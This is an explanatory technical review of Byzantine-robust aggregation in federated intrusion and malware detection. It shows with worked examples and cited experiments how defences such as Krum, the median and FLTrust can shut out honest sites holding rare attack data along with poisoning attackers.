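# Telling honest but unusual sites from malicious ones in federated intrusion and malware detection

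## How sites train a shared detector, and why an honest one can look malicious

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic or logs and raises an alert at signs of an attack. A malware detector checks programs, or the traffic they produce, for signs of malicious behaviour. Many of these detectors are now machine-learning models, which need labelled examples of attacks, and a single organisation rarely has enough of them. Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them. Here, a security federation means a group of organisations or devices that train a threat detector this way. A site means one participant (many papers write "client"), and an update means the change in parameters that a site sends.

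A site can be a company, a factory, the gateway that connects a building's devices to the internet, or a branch of a larger organization. *Entente* (2025), a design for federated detection on network logs, assumes regional branches that privacy law stops from exchanging raw logs. Plant operators have another reason to keep data private, because information about an industrial process can reveal production cycles and maintenance conditions. *Toward Realistic Privacy Risk in FL-Enabled OT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) points out that these details would help a spy or a saboteur.

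Joining mostly gives a site knowledge of attacks it has not met. Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2022) tested this in *CELEST* on web traffic logs from two universities. They added traffic from Mirai, malware that infects internet-connected devices, to one university's training data, and traffic from data-stealing malware to the other's. They scored detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. At the university with Mirai in its training data, a model trained only on local data scored 0.26 on the data-stealing malware, while the shared model scored 0.75.

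Shared training also lets a malicious or hijacked site spoil the detector for everyone. The usual defences discard or weaken updates that differ from the rest. A rare-threat site, meaning an honest site that alone or almost alone has seen a given attack, also sends an update that differs, so these defences can keep the other sites from getting the knowledge they joined for.

### One round of federated averaging

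The standard training method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues developed at Google for mobile phones and described in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). One round works as follows.

1. The server sends the current parameters $w^t$ to the sites.
2. Site $i$ trains from that starting point on its own dataset $D_i$. It takes a small batch $b$ of labelled records, computes how the model's error $\ell$ on the batch changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a short step in the direction that reduces the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. It repeats this over all its batches, usually several times.
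3. The site sends the server its new parameters $w_i^{t+1}$ or, equivalently, the update $u_i^t = w_i^{t+1} - w^t$.
4. The server averages the updates, weighting each site by its number of records, and adds the result to the model:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_j |D_j|}\, u_i^t .$$

The next round starts from $w^{t+1}$. When the clients are millions of phones, the server picks a random fraction of them each round. A federation of organisations is usually small enough for every site to take part in every round. Busnel and Lavaur call this setting cross-silo in *Federated Learning and Network Security*. In CELEST, each round covered thirty minutes of traffic.

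The weights in step 4 already put some rare-threat sites at a disadvantage. A small firm that holds one per cent of the records gets one per cent of the weight, whatever threats it has seen. In *Federated Learning in the Wild*, Doriguzzi-Corin, Sabel and colleagues (2025) warn that this weighting pulls the shared model towards the sites with the most data.

### How the sites' data differ, and how experiments imitate it

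Network data differs from site to site. If all the records were instead shuffled and dealt out at random, the data would be independent and identically distributed (IID), and the error measured at one site would equal, on average, the error over the federation. A hospital and a power company run different services over different protocols, so even their harmless traffic looks different. Busnel and Lavaur add that organisations install different security products. Herrera Logroño (2026) observes in *Federated Naive Bayes with Real Mixture of Gaussians and Institutional Governance Regularization* that a bank with mature controls and a government agency with weak ones also record different things. Attackers also choose their targets, so one site may face a type of attack that another never sees.

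These differences between sites are called heterogeneity, or non-IID data. In training, each site's local steps pull the parameters towards its own data, so honest updates point in different directions even without an attacker.

Researchers mostly simulate heterogeneity by splitting one public dataset among sites. For each class of traffic, they draw one share per site from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates proportions that sum to one. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the shares are. A large $\alpha$ gives every site a similar share of each class, while an $\alpha$ well below 1 puts most of a class on one or two sites. Herrera Logroño tested seven levels of unevenness on three traffic datasets, from 2009, 2015 and 2017. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues used an extreme split of a 2019 dataset, assigning each type of denial-of-service attack to a single site and giving the sites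 unequal amounts of data.

A split of this sort changes how much of each class a site holds, but the harmless traffic still comes from one test network, so normal traffic differs less between sites than it would between a hospital and a power company. An alternative is to use several datasets and give each group of sites its own. Villegas-Ch (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, built a pool of 71,980 behavioural traces from two collections of internet-connected device data and one of medical device data. Mixing sources adds real differences in behaviour, but it can also add differences that come only from how each laboratory recorded its traffic, and a defence may then separate groups of sites more easily than it would in practice. Ongun and colleagues had real logs, so they could instead divide each university's network by subnet,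 which gave them up to fifteen sites per university.

### Poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through the updates. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels on training records, for example by marking a malware family's traffic as harmless, and then trains normally. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself, for instance by scaling it up so that it outweighs the others. Either method can serve a broad aim, such as making the detector worse at everything, or a narrow one, such as planting a backdoor. A backdoored model works normally except on inputs that carry a feature the attacker chose, which it classifies as the attacker wants. In a threat detector, the likely uses are to let an attack through unnoticed or to overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

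Ongun and colleagues measured how much honest sites that know an attack help protect the shared detector. They built thirty sites from subnets. Attackers tried to pass off data theft as harmless traffic, while a few "helper" sites held correctly labelled examples of it. With one helper, a single attacker that amplified its update could do substantial damage over time, but with five helpers, comparable damage took five attackers. The helpers are rare-threat sites, so a defence that excludes them lets fewer attackers do the same damage.

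### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Theorists work with the worst case, a Byzantine site, which may send anything, through malice or fault. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average withstands even one such site. For example, if ten sites count equally and nine send 0, the tenth can make the average equal any value $U$ by sending $10U$. The paper lists "biases in the way the data samples are distributed among the processes" among the practical causes of Byzantine failure, so this early work already counted an honest site with unusual data as faulty.

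Robust aggregation replaces the average by a rule that limits what a minority of bad updates can do. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter, or coordinate, separately. Write $u_{i,k}$ for the $k$-th coordinate of site $i$'s update. The coordinate-wise median is

$$g_k = \operatorname{median}\{u_{1,k}, \dots, u_{n,k}\}.$$

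The trimmed mean drops the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the $n$ values, with $\beta$ below one half, and averages the set $U_k$ that remains:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{v \in U_k} v .$$

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks at whole updates. The operator first assumes a number $f$ of attackers. Each update then gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, a set written $N(i)$:

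$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 .$$

The server keeps the one update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. The guarantee requires $2f+2 < n$, so with ten sites it holds for at most three attackers.

Keeping a single update wastes the work of the other honest sites. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, a set $S_m$:

$$g = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in S_m} u_i .$$

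Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, note that practitioners clearly prefer multi-Krum to Krum, and they gave the first proof that multi-Krum is robust, nine years after it appeared. Versions of multi-Krum differ in small ways that don't affect the examples below. The original picks one update, removes it and repeats the process on the rest, whereas the usual form ranks all the scores once. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) leaves out the $f$ furthest updates when scoring, whereas the original leaves out $f+1$.

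The guarantees depend on honest sites being statistically alike. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true direction of improvement, and Yin and colleagues assume that every record at every site comes from one distribution. If these assumptions hold, an update far from the others is good evidence that something is wrong with it. In a security federation, though, an honest site may send such an update only because it faced an unusual number of attacks that week.

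### Ten sites and a worm

Suppose ten sites of equal size train a shared detector, and raising one of its parameters makes it more likely to flag traffic from a worm (malware that spreads by itself from machine to machine). Nine sites have never encountered the worm and send a change of about 0 for that parameter. The tenth is infected, has labelled the worm's traffic correctly, and sends +1.

The mean is 0.1, so a tenth of the signal gets through, and it can build up over many rounds. The median is about 0, and so is the trimmed mean with $\beta = 0.1$, which drops the +1 and one of the zeros. For Krum, suppose the operator allows for three attackers, so that each site's score is the sum of squared distances to its $10-3-2 = 5$ nearest neighbours. Each of the nine ordinary sites has eight others at 0, so its score is 0. The infected site's five nearest neighbours are all at distance 1, so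 its score is $5 \times 1^2 = 5$. Krum returns 0, and multi-Krum with $m = 7$ averages seven zeros. The worm's signal therefore never enters the shared model, in this round or any later one.

If the tenth site is instead an attacker that sends −1 to pass the worm off as harmless traffic, its five nearest neighbours are again at distance 1.

| Tenth site | Value sent | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum score, tenth site | Krum score, others |
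|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, has met the worm | +1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Attacker hiding the worm | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The match does not depend on the numbers chosen, because reversing the sign of every update leaves all the distances between them unchanged. Any rule that uses only those distances must therefore treat the two sites alike, whatever its $f$ or threshold. The server can read the sign, but it would also need to know which sign improves detection of the worm, and in a network with thousands of parameters nobody knows that without some worm traffic to test on.

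Real updates have many coordinates, and honest sites differ in most of them. Krum compares whole updates, so it may fail to single out a worm site whose one unusual coordinate differs only slightly compared with the ordinary variation between sites. The median handles each coordinate separately, so it removes the +1 however closely the rest of the update matches the others.

When more than one honest site is unusual, Multi-Krum can exclude them and keep attackers instead. Bareilles and colleagues use a configuration that fits the same ten sites. Three honest sites have encountered the worm and send −1 (in their sign convention), four honest sites send 0, and three attackers send 0.99. With five neighbours each, the sites at 0 score about 1.96, the attackers about 2.94, and the honest sites at −1 score 3. Multi-Krum with $m=7$ keeps the seven sites with the lowest scores. These are the four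 sites at 0 and all three attackers, because the attackers are slightly closer to 0 than the honest sites at −1 are. It returns about +0.42, while the average of the honest sites is −0.43.

Every scheme for telling a rare-threat site from an attacker must therefore add information or an assumption. The server can test updates on clean data it holds, or the sites can test one another's models. A designer can also assume that attackers coordinate and resemble each other more than honest sites do. Each option has a drawback. Busnel and Lavaur consider a test set on the server often impractical when sites differ, because building a representative one would require knowing what the sites' data look like. Researchers have also proved that robust training can tolerate only a limited amount of difference between honest sites, whatever rule it uses.

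In DTrust, the defence in CELEST, each site keeps a small set of verified records and checks every new shared model against it. If the model has become markedly worse, the site sends its set to the server. The server confirms the malicious samples with threat-intelligence services such as VirusTotal, rebuilds the model with one site left out at a time, and removes a site whose update caused the damage. In the thirty-site test, five attackers with amplified updates lowered the detection score for data theft from 0.93 to 0.11, and limiting the size of each update did not prevent it. DTrust brought the score back to 0.93. The confirmation step suits malware that somebody has already catalogued. The first site to meet a new malware family holds samples that those services may not list yet, so its complaint could fail.

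### Two errors, and the measures that hide one of them

A defence can wrongly exclude honest sites or admit attackers. The honest rejection rate is the share of honest sites' updates that the defence excludes. For admitted attackers, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's target inputs that the poisoned model misclassifies as the attacker intended.

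Multi-Krum shows the trade-off between excluding attackers and keeping honest sites. With $m = n-f$, it drops $f$ updates in every round, whether or not there are attackers. If all ten sites are honest and $f=3$, three are dropped each round, an honest rejection rate of 30 per cent. Lowering $f$ to 1 drops only one honest site, but if three attackers then join, at least two of their updates are accepted. The honest sites dropped are those whose updates are furthest from the rest. In 2026, researchers measured exclusions of this kind on simulated oilfield sites.

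Overall accuracy barely reflects any of this. If worm traffic makes up one record in a thousand, a detector that misses all of it can still be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Macro-F1 is more sensitive because it averages a separate score for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Each score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of cases found). If a detector identifies nine of ten classes perfectly but misses the worm altogether, macro-F1 is about 0.90. Identifying which site lost its protection still requires results per class and per site.

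Villegas-Ch's experiment shows how a good overall score can hide missed attacks. Plain federated averaging kept an area under the ROC curve of 0.995, which means that a randomly chosen attack almost always got a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless trace. But recall fell to 0.530, from 0.993 for a model trained on pooled data. For the medical devices it was 0.290, because most attacks on them scored below the alarm threshold. The loss came from heterogeneity under ordinary averaging, so a study that blames a defence for missed attacks needs the same federation without the defence as a baseline. Comparing results between papers is even harder because the field lacks standard evaluation metrics, which Hernández-Ramos, Karopoulos and colleagues (2023) named as an open problem after reviewing 104 works in *Intrusion Detection based on Federated Learning*.

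### What has run on operators' own data

Published work on security federations relies almost entirely on simulation. Typically, a research group divides a public dataset among simulated sites on its own machines and designates some of them as attackers. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues were more careful than most and gave each site its own virtual machine, but their traffic still came from a 2019 benchmark. In October 2026, *Toward Realistic Privacy Risk in FL-Enabled OT Intrusion Detection Systems* described a realistic federated testbed for industrial plants as work in progress.

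Some projects have come closer. *The More, the Better?* (2021) studied how to detect the domain names that malware generates to reach its controllers. It used real data from two universities, the Czech research network CESNET and the manufacturer Siemens, but simulated the collaboration between them. SAPPAN, a European project, set out to build threat detection across organisations through shared models, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. *FedXAI4DNS*, a talk by Grammatikou (2025), presented a federated approach to the same domain-name problem for national research networks. Neither SAPPAN's stated aims nor the talk is a published record of a federation in operation.

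CELEST is the clearest exception. In June 2021, Ongun and colleagues trained it for ten days on live traffic from two universities while a modified Mirai spread among vulnerable machines they had set up. Only the first university had labels for this attack, and a local model at the second could not detect it. The shared model scored 0.24 there after three days of training and 0.93 after ten. It also found 42 malicious web addresses that the universities' commercial detection system had missed, and VirusTotal confirmed them. Ongun and colleagues published the journal version in September 2025.

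Everything the second university learned about that attack came from one rare-threat site. The deployment did not test whether a defence would have accepted that site's contribution, because the poisoning experiments used the thirty simulated sites. Two sites are also too few for the rules above, since the median of two values is their mean and Krum needs at least five sites to tolerate one attacker.

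## The 2020 image experiment in which a defence shut out honest sites with rare data

A year before CELEST ran on live traffic, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) used photographs to test whether a defence accepts honest sites that hold rare data. Their paper, *Attack of the Tails*, mainly aimed to show that one kind of backdoor is hard to keep out. The attacker picks real but unusual inputs that hardly any other site has in its training data, and trains its model to misclassify them. The researchers then gave the same inputs, correctly labelled, to some honest sites. The rules that stopped the attacker also shut out these honest sites.

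### Eleven sites with pictures of one airline

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Wang and colleagues split the training images unevenly among 200 simulated sites ($\alpha = 0.5$), and the server drew ten sites at random in each round. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest Airlines planes, so they downloaded 245 photographs of them, set 49 aside for testing and rotated the rest to make 784 training images. They divided these among the attacker, which labelled its share as trucks, and ten honest sites, which labelled theirs as airplanes. An even split would give each of the eleven about 71 Southwest images, alongside an average of 250 ordinary ones.

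Wang and colleagues then counted how often each rule accepted each site's update. Krum, which keeps one update per round, never selected any of the eleven. The ten honest holders made up a twentieth of the sites, so a random choice would have picked one of them about once in twenty rounds. Multi-Krum occasionally selected them, but only in rounds when the server had drawn several honest holders together.

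Krum's score accounts for both results. Suppose, as a simplification, that any two ordinary updates lie at squared distance $d$. Training on the planes shifts an update further, by a squared length $e$, in a direction that no ordinary site's data produce. A holder then lies at squared distance $d+e$ from every ordinary site, but only $d$ from another honest holder, because the same images shift both in the same way. With $k = n-f-2$ neighbours counted and $h$ honest holders in the round, each holder scores

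$$s = kd + (k-h+1)\,e .$$

With ten sites and $f=2$, $k=6$. A lone holder scores $6d+6e$, while an ordinary site scores $6d$. Three holders score $6d+4e$ each, which is still too high for Krum to select. Multi-Krum drops two updates and keeps eight, so it must keep at least one of the three. With two holders, the outcome depends on chance, because an ordinary site with an odd mix of classes may score higher than they do.

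The server draws ten of the 200 sites at random, so an honest holder that enters a round will be joined by at least one other honest holder about one time in three. The attacker gets no support from honest holders, because its labels push the model towards "truck" while theirs push it towards "airplane".

Wang and colleagues also tried a defence that adds random noise to the averaged model instead of selecting sites. It blocked the backdoor, but as they raised the noise, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary images.

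### One honest site among ninety

In the first experiment, the honest sites also differed in their ordinary images, which could have influenced the selection. For the second, Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 at random across 90 sites so that all had the same mix, and every site took part in every round. One honest site received 588 extra photographs of planes from another airline, WOW, correctly labelled as airplanes. The attacker trained on its mislabelled Southwest planes for 50 rounds in a row.

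They measured the result by accuracy parity, which holds when the model is equally accurate on every site's data. If $p_i$ is the accuracy on site $i$'s data, the ratio

$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{\min_i p_i}{\max_i p_i}$$

is 1 when all sites are served equally well and 0 when the model gets everything wrong at some site. Under Krum the attacker stayed out, but so did the honest site with the WOW planes. The shared model classified those planes poorly and the ratio was low. Without a defence the ratio was better and the backdoor got in.

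Almost all the loss from using Krum occurred at one site, because the ordinary images were the same everywhere. Any ordinary site's update is a fair substitute for another's, so these sites lose little when Krum keeps only one update.

The set-up was extreme, though. With 50,000 images spread over 90 sites, each site had about 556 ordinary images, so WOW planes made up more than half of the unusual site's data. This made the site's update stand out and the loss visible in the AP ratio. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of ordinary records right at every site and all rare records wrong. If half of a site's records are rare, its accuracy is 40 per cent and the ratio is 0.5. If one record in a hundred is rare, its accuracy is 79.2 per cent and the ratio is 0.99, although the model still gets every rare record wrong. Accuracy parity is therefore a poor way to detect lost protection in a security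 federation, where a dangerous attack may account for very few records.

### Honest holders weaken the backdoor

Another of the experiments suggests what a defence loses by excluding such sites. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker all, half or a tenth of the unusual examples, and gave honest sites the rest with correct labels. On all five tasks they tested, including recognising handwritten digits and classifying the sentiment of tweets, the backdoor grew weaker as the honest share rose. Their explanation is that honest training on the same inputs erases what the attacker has planted. With an even split, however, the attack was still fairly strong.

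We can infer that a defence which excludes honest holders of rare data also removes the data that would counter an attack on those inputs. That does not help the attack if the defence also excludes the attacker, as Krum did in both fairness experiments. But that attacker could only falsify its data and then train normally. A more capable attacker, which also controlled its training and kept its update close to the current shared model, got past every defence in the study. Krum made this attack stronger because it could accept the backdoored update and ignore the honest ones. If honest holders of rare data had taken part in such a round, Krum might well have discarded the only updates that could repair the damage. Wang and colleagues didn't measure this, because they ran the two kinds of test separately. The thirty-site test of CELEST on network logs supports half of the inference, because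 an attacker there also did less damage when more honest sites held correctly labelled examples.

### From photographs to network traffic

Krum's score isn't specific to images, so it penalizes the lone infected site in the worm example in the same way as a lone site with images of Southwest planes. The size of the penalty may differ a lot, because it depends on how much of the site's data is unusual and how much ordinary updates vary.

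The rare photographs also belonged to a class that was already in the model's training data. A model trained on other airplanes will probably recognise some Southwest planes even without examples of them. A new malware family may have much less in common with the detector's training data, in which case excluding the site that has examples of it would harm detection more.

The number of sites also matters. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) write in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that federations of organisations usually have no more than a hundred participants, and intrusion detection tests often use far fewer. *BRFID* (2026) used three sites, one of them malicious, which is too few for Krum's guarantee to cover even one attacker.

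The other big difference is random selection. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a rule's resistance depends on who takes part in a given round as well as on the overall share of attackers. Who takes part also matters for an honest site with rare data. In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, the other participants changed from round to round and sometimes included another holder of such data. In a fixed federation of ten companies, two infected sites support each other in every round, while a single infected site never has that support. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) suggests how rigid the choice can become. With four sites and a given random seed, Krum tended to pick the same site whichever broad attack the malicious one was running, because the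 honest updates hardly changed. A site that is passed over under these conditions may be excluded permanently.

### What later tests repeat and what they qualify

The closest parallel with real organisations comes from medicine. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight aggregation rules on three datasets that keep the actual division of records between four to six hospitals or regions. When all sites counted equally, the median, the trimmed mean and two related rules discounted whichever site sent the most atypical updates. For heart disease that was the smallest hospital, with 6 per cent of the records. For breast cancer and skin lesions it tended to be the larger sites, so being large does not protect a site. Weighting sites by their number of records creates a different problem. One centre held 53 per cent of the skin images, so a weighted median simply matched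 that centre's updates.

Malkani also measured separately the accuracy lost to an attack and the accuracy lost because the attacker's honest data was missing, which other studies mix together. Each attack was paired with a run in which the same hospital took no part. When the largest skin centre attacked, the rules that ignore size lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points of accuracy because its honest data was missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack itself. That centre held half the images, which makes it a special case, but the comparison shows that losing a site's data can reduce accuracy more than the attack the defence is meant to stop.

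Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, also used CIFAR-10, with 100 sites, ten of which took part in each round. Against one backdoor attack, Multi-Krum rejected 50.8 per cent of honest updates and still accepted 57 per cent of malicious ones. Their defence, FedMAST, rejected between 4 and 24 per cent of honest updates, depending on the attack. Five sites accounted for a third of these rejections, although they sent only 6.5 per cent of the honest updates. In one test with very uneven data, five honest sites had 83 per cent of their updates rejected, compared with 19 per cent for the others.

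Those five sites had an ordinary mix of classes, which complicates the view that defences exclude sites for having rare data. The most common class made up 43.3 per cent of their images, compared with 45.9 per cent across all sites. Something other than the labels made their updates look suspicious, and Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to natural variation that resembles an attack. The data may still have been unusual in ways that label counts miss, since a Southwest plane counts as an airplane like any other. Either way, an operator can't tell from the class mix alone which sites a defence will exclude.

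An attacker can also look more normal than an honest site. In *Coward* (2025), a malicious site's updates were slightly smaller than most honest sites' and pointed in an ordinary direction, while some honest sites with a lot of skewed data stood out.

Some newer defences exclude far fewer honest sites than the 2020 experiments did. In tests on uneven image data, *FL-CLEANER* (2025) blocked no honest sites during attacks and fewer than 1 per cent when there was no attacker. However, a low average can hide a few honest sites that are excluded most of the time, as FedMAST's errors show.

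Other researchers looked for a second measurement to tell the two kinds of site apart. A shared model has a high error on both rare data and wrongly labelled data, so *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds a score, computed without labels, for how clearly the model separates a site's records into groups. Blurred groups would explain a high error, so the data are probably rare. If the error is high even though the groups are clear, the labels are probably wrong. The method suits honest mistakes better than attacks, because each site computes both numbers itself and a malicious site could report false values.

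Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, studied training that gives more influence to sites where the shared model does badly, which enlarges those sites' updates. An existing filter that removes large updates rejected 22 to 36 per cent of the updates from the fifth of honest sites with the highest error. In FUSE, the server holds 20 trusted examples of each class and uses them to work out the update that each class would produce. It then rejects updates that are implausibly large or that don't resemble any mixture of these class updates. FUSE rejected 0 to 10 per cent of the updates from the same group of honest sites and removed 86 to nearly 100 per cent of the attackers' updates.

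As with multi-Krum, the operator has to guess the number of attackers. When Sun and colleagues set FUSE for four attackers when there were none, it dropped four of ten honest updates every round, but accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 93.83 to 93.78 per cent. FUSE's guarantees also assume that a given class looks the same at every site. More fundamentally, if the server has no examples of a rare new attack, an honest update from a site that has seen it may not resemble any mixture of the classes the server does have, and FUSE could then reject it as malicious.

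## A 2026 test on simulated oilfield sites: who is excluded, and what a trusted reference changes

Tests on photographs and hospital records are a poor guide to how often a defence would exclude honest sites from a security federation. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PVBRF-ID*, using industrial network traffic and ten simulated oilfield sites. They recorded which sites' updates the multi-Krum defence accepted, then tried an alternative in which the server holds a small clean dataset, called a root set. The server trains on this set in every round and compares each site's update with its own.

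### What the sites gain from each other

The traffic came from Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of flows (records of single network connections) from industrial and other internet-connected devices. Its 15 classes are normal traffic and 14 types of attack. Aljumaily and colleagues drew a sample of 222,947 flows, with about 10,000 from most attack types. The sample had only 1,214 flows of man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker intercepts traffic between two machines, and 1,001 of fingerprinting, in which the attacker probes machines to find out what they run.

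The researchers split each class among the ten sites with $\alpha = 0.5$. Each site received between 6,572 and 38,532 flows, and attacks made up 14 to 95 per cent of a site's data. All ten sites trained a small neural network with 2,319 parameters for 30 rounds. The researchers repeated every run with ten random seeds, which changed both the split and the training.

With no attackers, federated averaging reached a macro-F1 of 0.706. Models that sites trained alone reached 0.536, and a model trained on the pooled traffic reached 0.716. Sharing updates therefore achieved about 94 per cent of the improvement possible from sharing the traffic itself.

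Much of the gain came from attacks that a site rarely sees. Between the local model and the shared one, recall rose from 0.73 to 1.00 on man-in-the-middle attacks, from 0.77 to 0.99 on one kind of denial-of-service flood, and from 0.38 to 0.61 on password attacks. The local figures are rough because they come from one site's model, averaged over the seeds. Some classes did not improve. Recall fell from 0.60 to 0.49 on SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, and from 0.14 to 0.11 on fingerprinting, the rarest class. The pooled model did no better on fingerprinting (0.10), so the problem there lies in the features or the model, and no aggregation rule could fix it.

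### Which sites multi-Krum drops

Aljumaily and colleagues configured multi-Krum to handle three attackers, so it rejected 30 per cent of the updates even when all ten sites were honest. It rejected some sites' updates more often than others'.

To show this, the researchers gave each site an atypicality score, the total variation distance between its class mix and that of the root set. If $p_i(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in site $i$'s data and $q(c)$ is its share in the root set, the score is

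$$a_i = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{c} \lvert p_i(c) - q(c) \rvert ,$$

which is 0 when the two mixes match and 1 when they have no class in common. Multi-Krum accepted the most typical third of sites 93.5 per cent of the time and the most atypical third 40.7 per cent of the time. Over 30 rounds, that is about 28 acceptances for a typical site and 12 for an atypical one. The rank correlation between atypicality and the number of acceptances was −0.62.

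An earlier defence for image models helps to explain the pattern. *BOBA* (2022) starts from the observation that when sites differ only in their class mix, each honest update is close to a weighted average of one typical update per class. If $v_c$ is the update that class $c$ alone would produce, then

$$u_i - u_j \approx \sum_c \bigl( p_i(c) - p_j(c) \bigr)\, v_c ,$$

so two sites' updates lie far apart when their class mixes do, and a site with an odd mix has no near neighbours to improve its multi-Krum score. *BOBA* calls the result selection bias, because the rule keeps choosing some honest sites over others, round after round, and this tilts the shared model towards their data.

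Assuming that some sites are attackers loosens the upper bound on plain Krum's error even when every site is honest. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) bounds the squared error above by $6(n-f)/(n-f-\hat f)$ times the variance of the honest updates, where $n$ is the number of sites, $f$ is the true number of attackers and $\hat f$ is the number the operator assumes. With ten honest sites and no attackers, this factor rises from 6 at $\hat f = 0$ to about 8.6 at $\hat f = 3$.

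The oilfield results suggest that multi-Krum's exclusions may matter most when no site is attacking. Its macro-F1 was 0.690 with no attackers and 0.693 when three of the ten sites attacked, probably because the three attackers filled the three places on the reject list and all seven honest sites were kept. This is a guess, since Aljumaily and colleagues did not report how often multi-Krum rejected honest sites under attack.

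### FLTrust and the root set

A server with clean data of its own can judge an update without asking whether it resembles the other sites' updates. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, made this idea popular. Their server collects a root set of about 100 labelled examples and, in each round, trains on it from the current shared model, just as a site would. This gives a reference update $g_0$. Each site's update $g_i$ then receives a trust score, the cosine of its angle to the reference, with negative values set to zero:

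$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0 \rangle}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_0 \rVert}\right).$$

The server rescales every update to the length of the reference, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge update, and averages the results with the trust scores as weights:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} TS_j} \sum_{i} TS_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i .$$

The server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, and they can be in the majority. Cao and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets and one of smartphone sensor readings. It withstood attacks, including ones designed against it, with 40 to 60 per cent of sites malicious, depending on the dataset. On handwritten digits split unevenly among 100 sites, a fifth of them malicious, its error stayed between 5 and 6 per cent under every attack they tried. A model trained on the root set alone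 had an error of 21 per cent, so using the sites' data removed most of that error, even under attack.

The worm from the ten-site example shows what such a score does to a rare-threat site. Let an update have two parts, one for what every site is learning and one for the worm. The root set contains no worm traffic, so the reference is $(1, 0)$, and the nine ordinary sites also send $(1, 0)$. The infected site sends $(1, b)$, where $b$ measures how much it has to teach about the worm. Its trust score is $1/\sqrt{1+b^2}$, and after rescaling and weighting, the worm part of the new shared update is

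$$\frac{b/(1+b^2)}{9 + 1/\sqrt{1+b^2}} .$$

For $b = 1$ this is about 0.05, half of the 0.1 that a plain average would pass on. For $b = 3$ it is about 0.03, where a plain average would give 0.3. FLTrust lets some of the signal through, whereas the median removes all of it, but beyond a certain point the site's influence shrinks as $b$ grows. An attacker that sends $(1, -b)$ to hide the worm gets the same score as the honest site, because the reference has no worm part to compare with.

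Including some worm traffic in the root set changes this. If the reference is $(1, 1)$, the infected site's $(1, 1)$ scores 1 and the attacker's $(1, -1)$ scores 0. A root set thus provides the information that distances between updates do not, but only for the attacks it contains.

Cao and colleagues acknowledged that FLTrust depends on a representative root set. Their proof assumes that the root set and every site's data come from one distribution, the same assumption that weakens the guarantees of Krum and the median. They also tested root sets that over-represented one class. On the uneven digits, errors were at most 8 per cent when 40 per cent of the root set came from a single class. At 80 per cent, an attack designed for FLTrust raised the error to 90 per cent. When the whole root set came from one class, the error was 80 per cent even without an attacker.

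Later work criticizes FLTrust's use of zero weights. *FoggyTrust* (2026) points out that FLTrust may distrust honest updates simply because they differ from the root set's update. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, object that FLTrust entirely excludes sites with very skewed data, along with the attackers. Their method turns each update partway towards the reference instead of reducing its weight to zero. In a test on images with a noise attack, the method lost accuracy when they removed three classes from the root set, but it still did better than FLTrust did with a complete root set.

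### A norm bound and a cosine threshold

Aljumaily and colleagues use the reference to accept or reject, and give accepted updates equal weight. Their root set has 1,500 flows. If $r_t$ is the root update in round $t$ and $u_i$ is a site's update, the site passes when

$$\lVert u_i \rVert \le \kappa \lVert r_t \rVert \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(u_i, r_t) \ge \tau .$$

The norm multiplier $\kappa$ limits an update's length, and the cosine threshold $\tau$ limits its angle from the reference. The largest permitted angle is 90 degrees at $\tau = 0$ and about 107 degrees at $\tau = -0.3$. The lower threshold allows updates that point slightly against the reference, so that honest sites with skewed data can be included.

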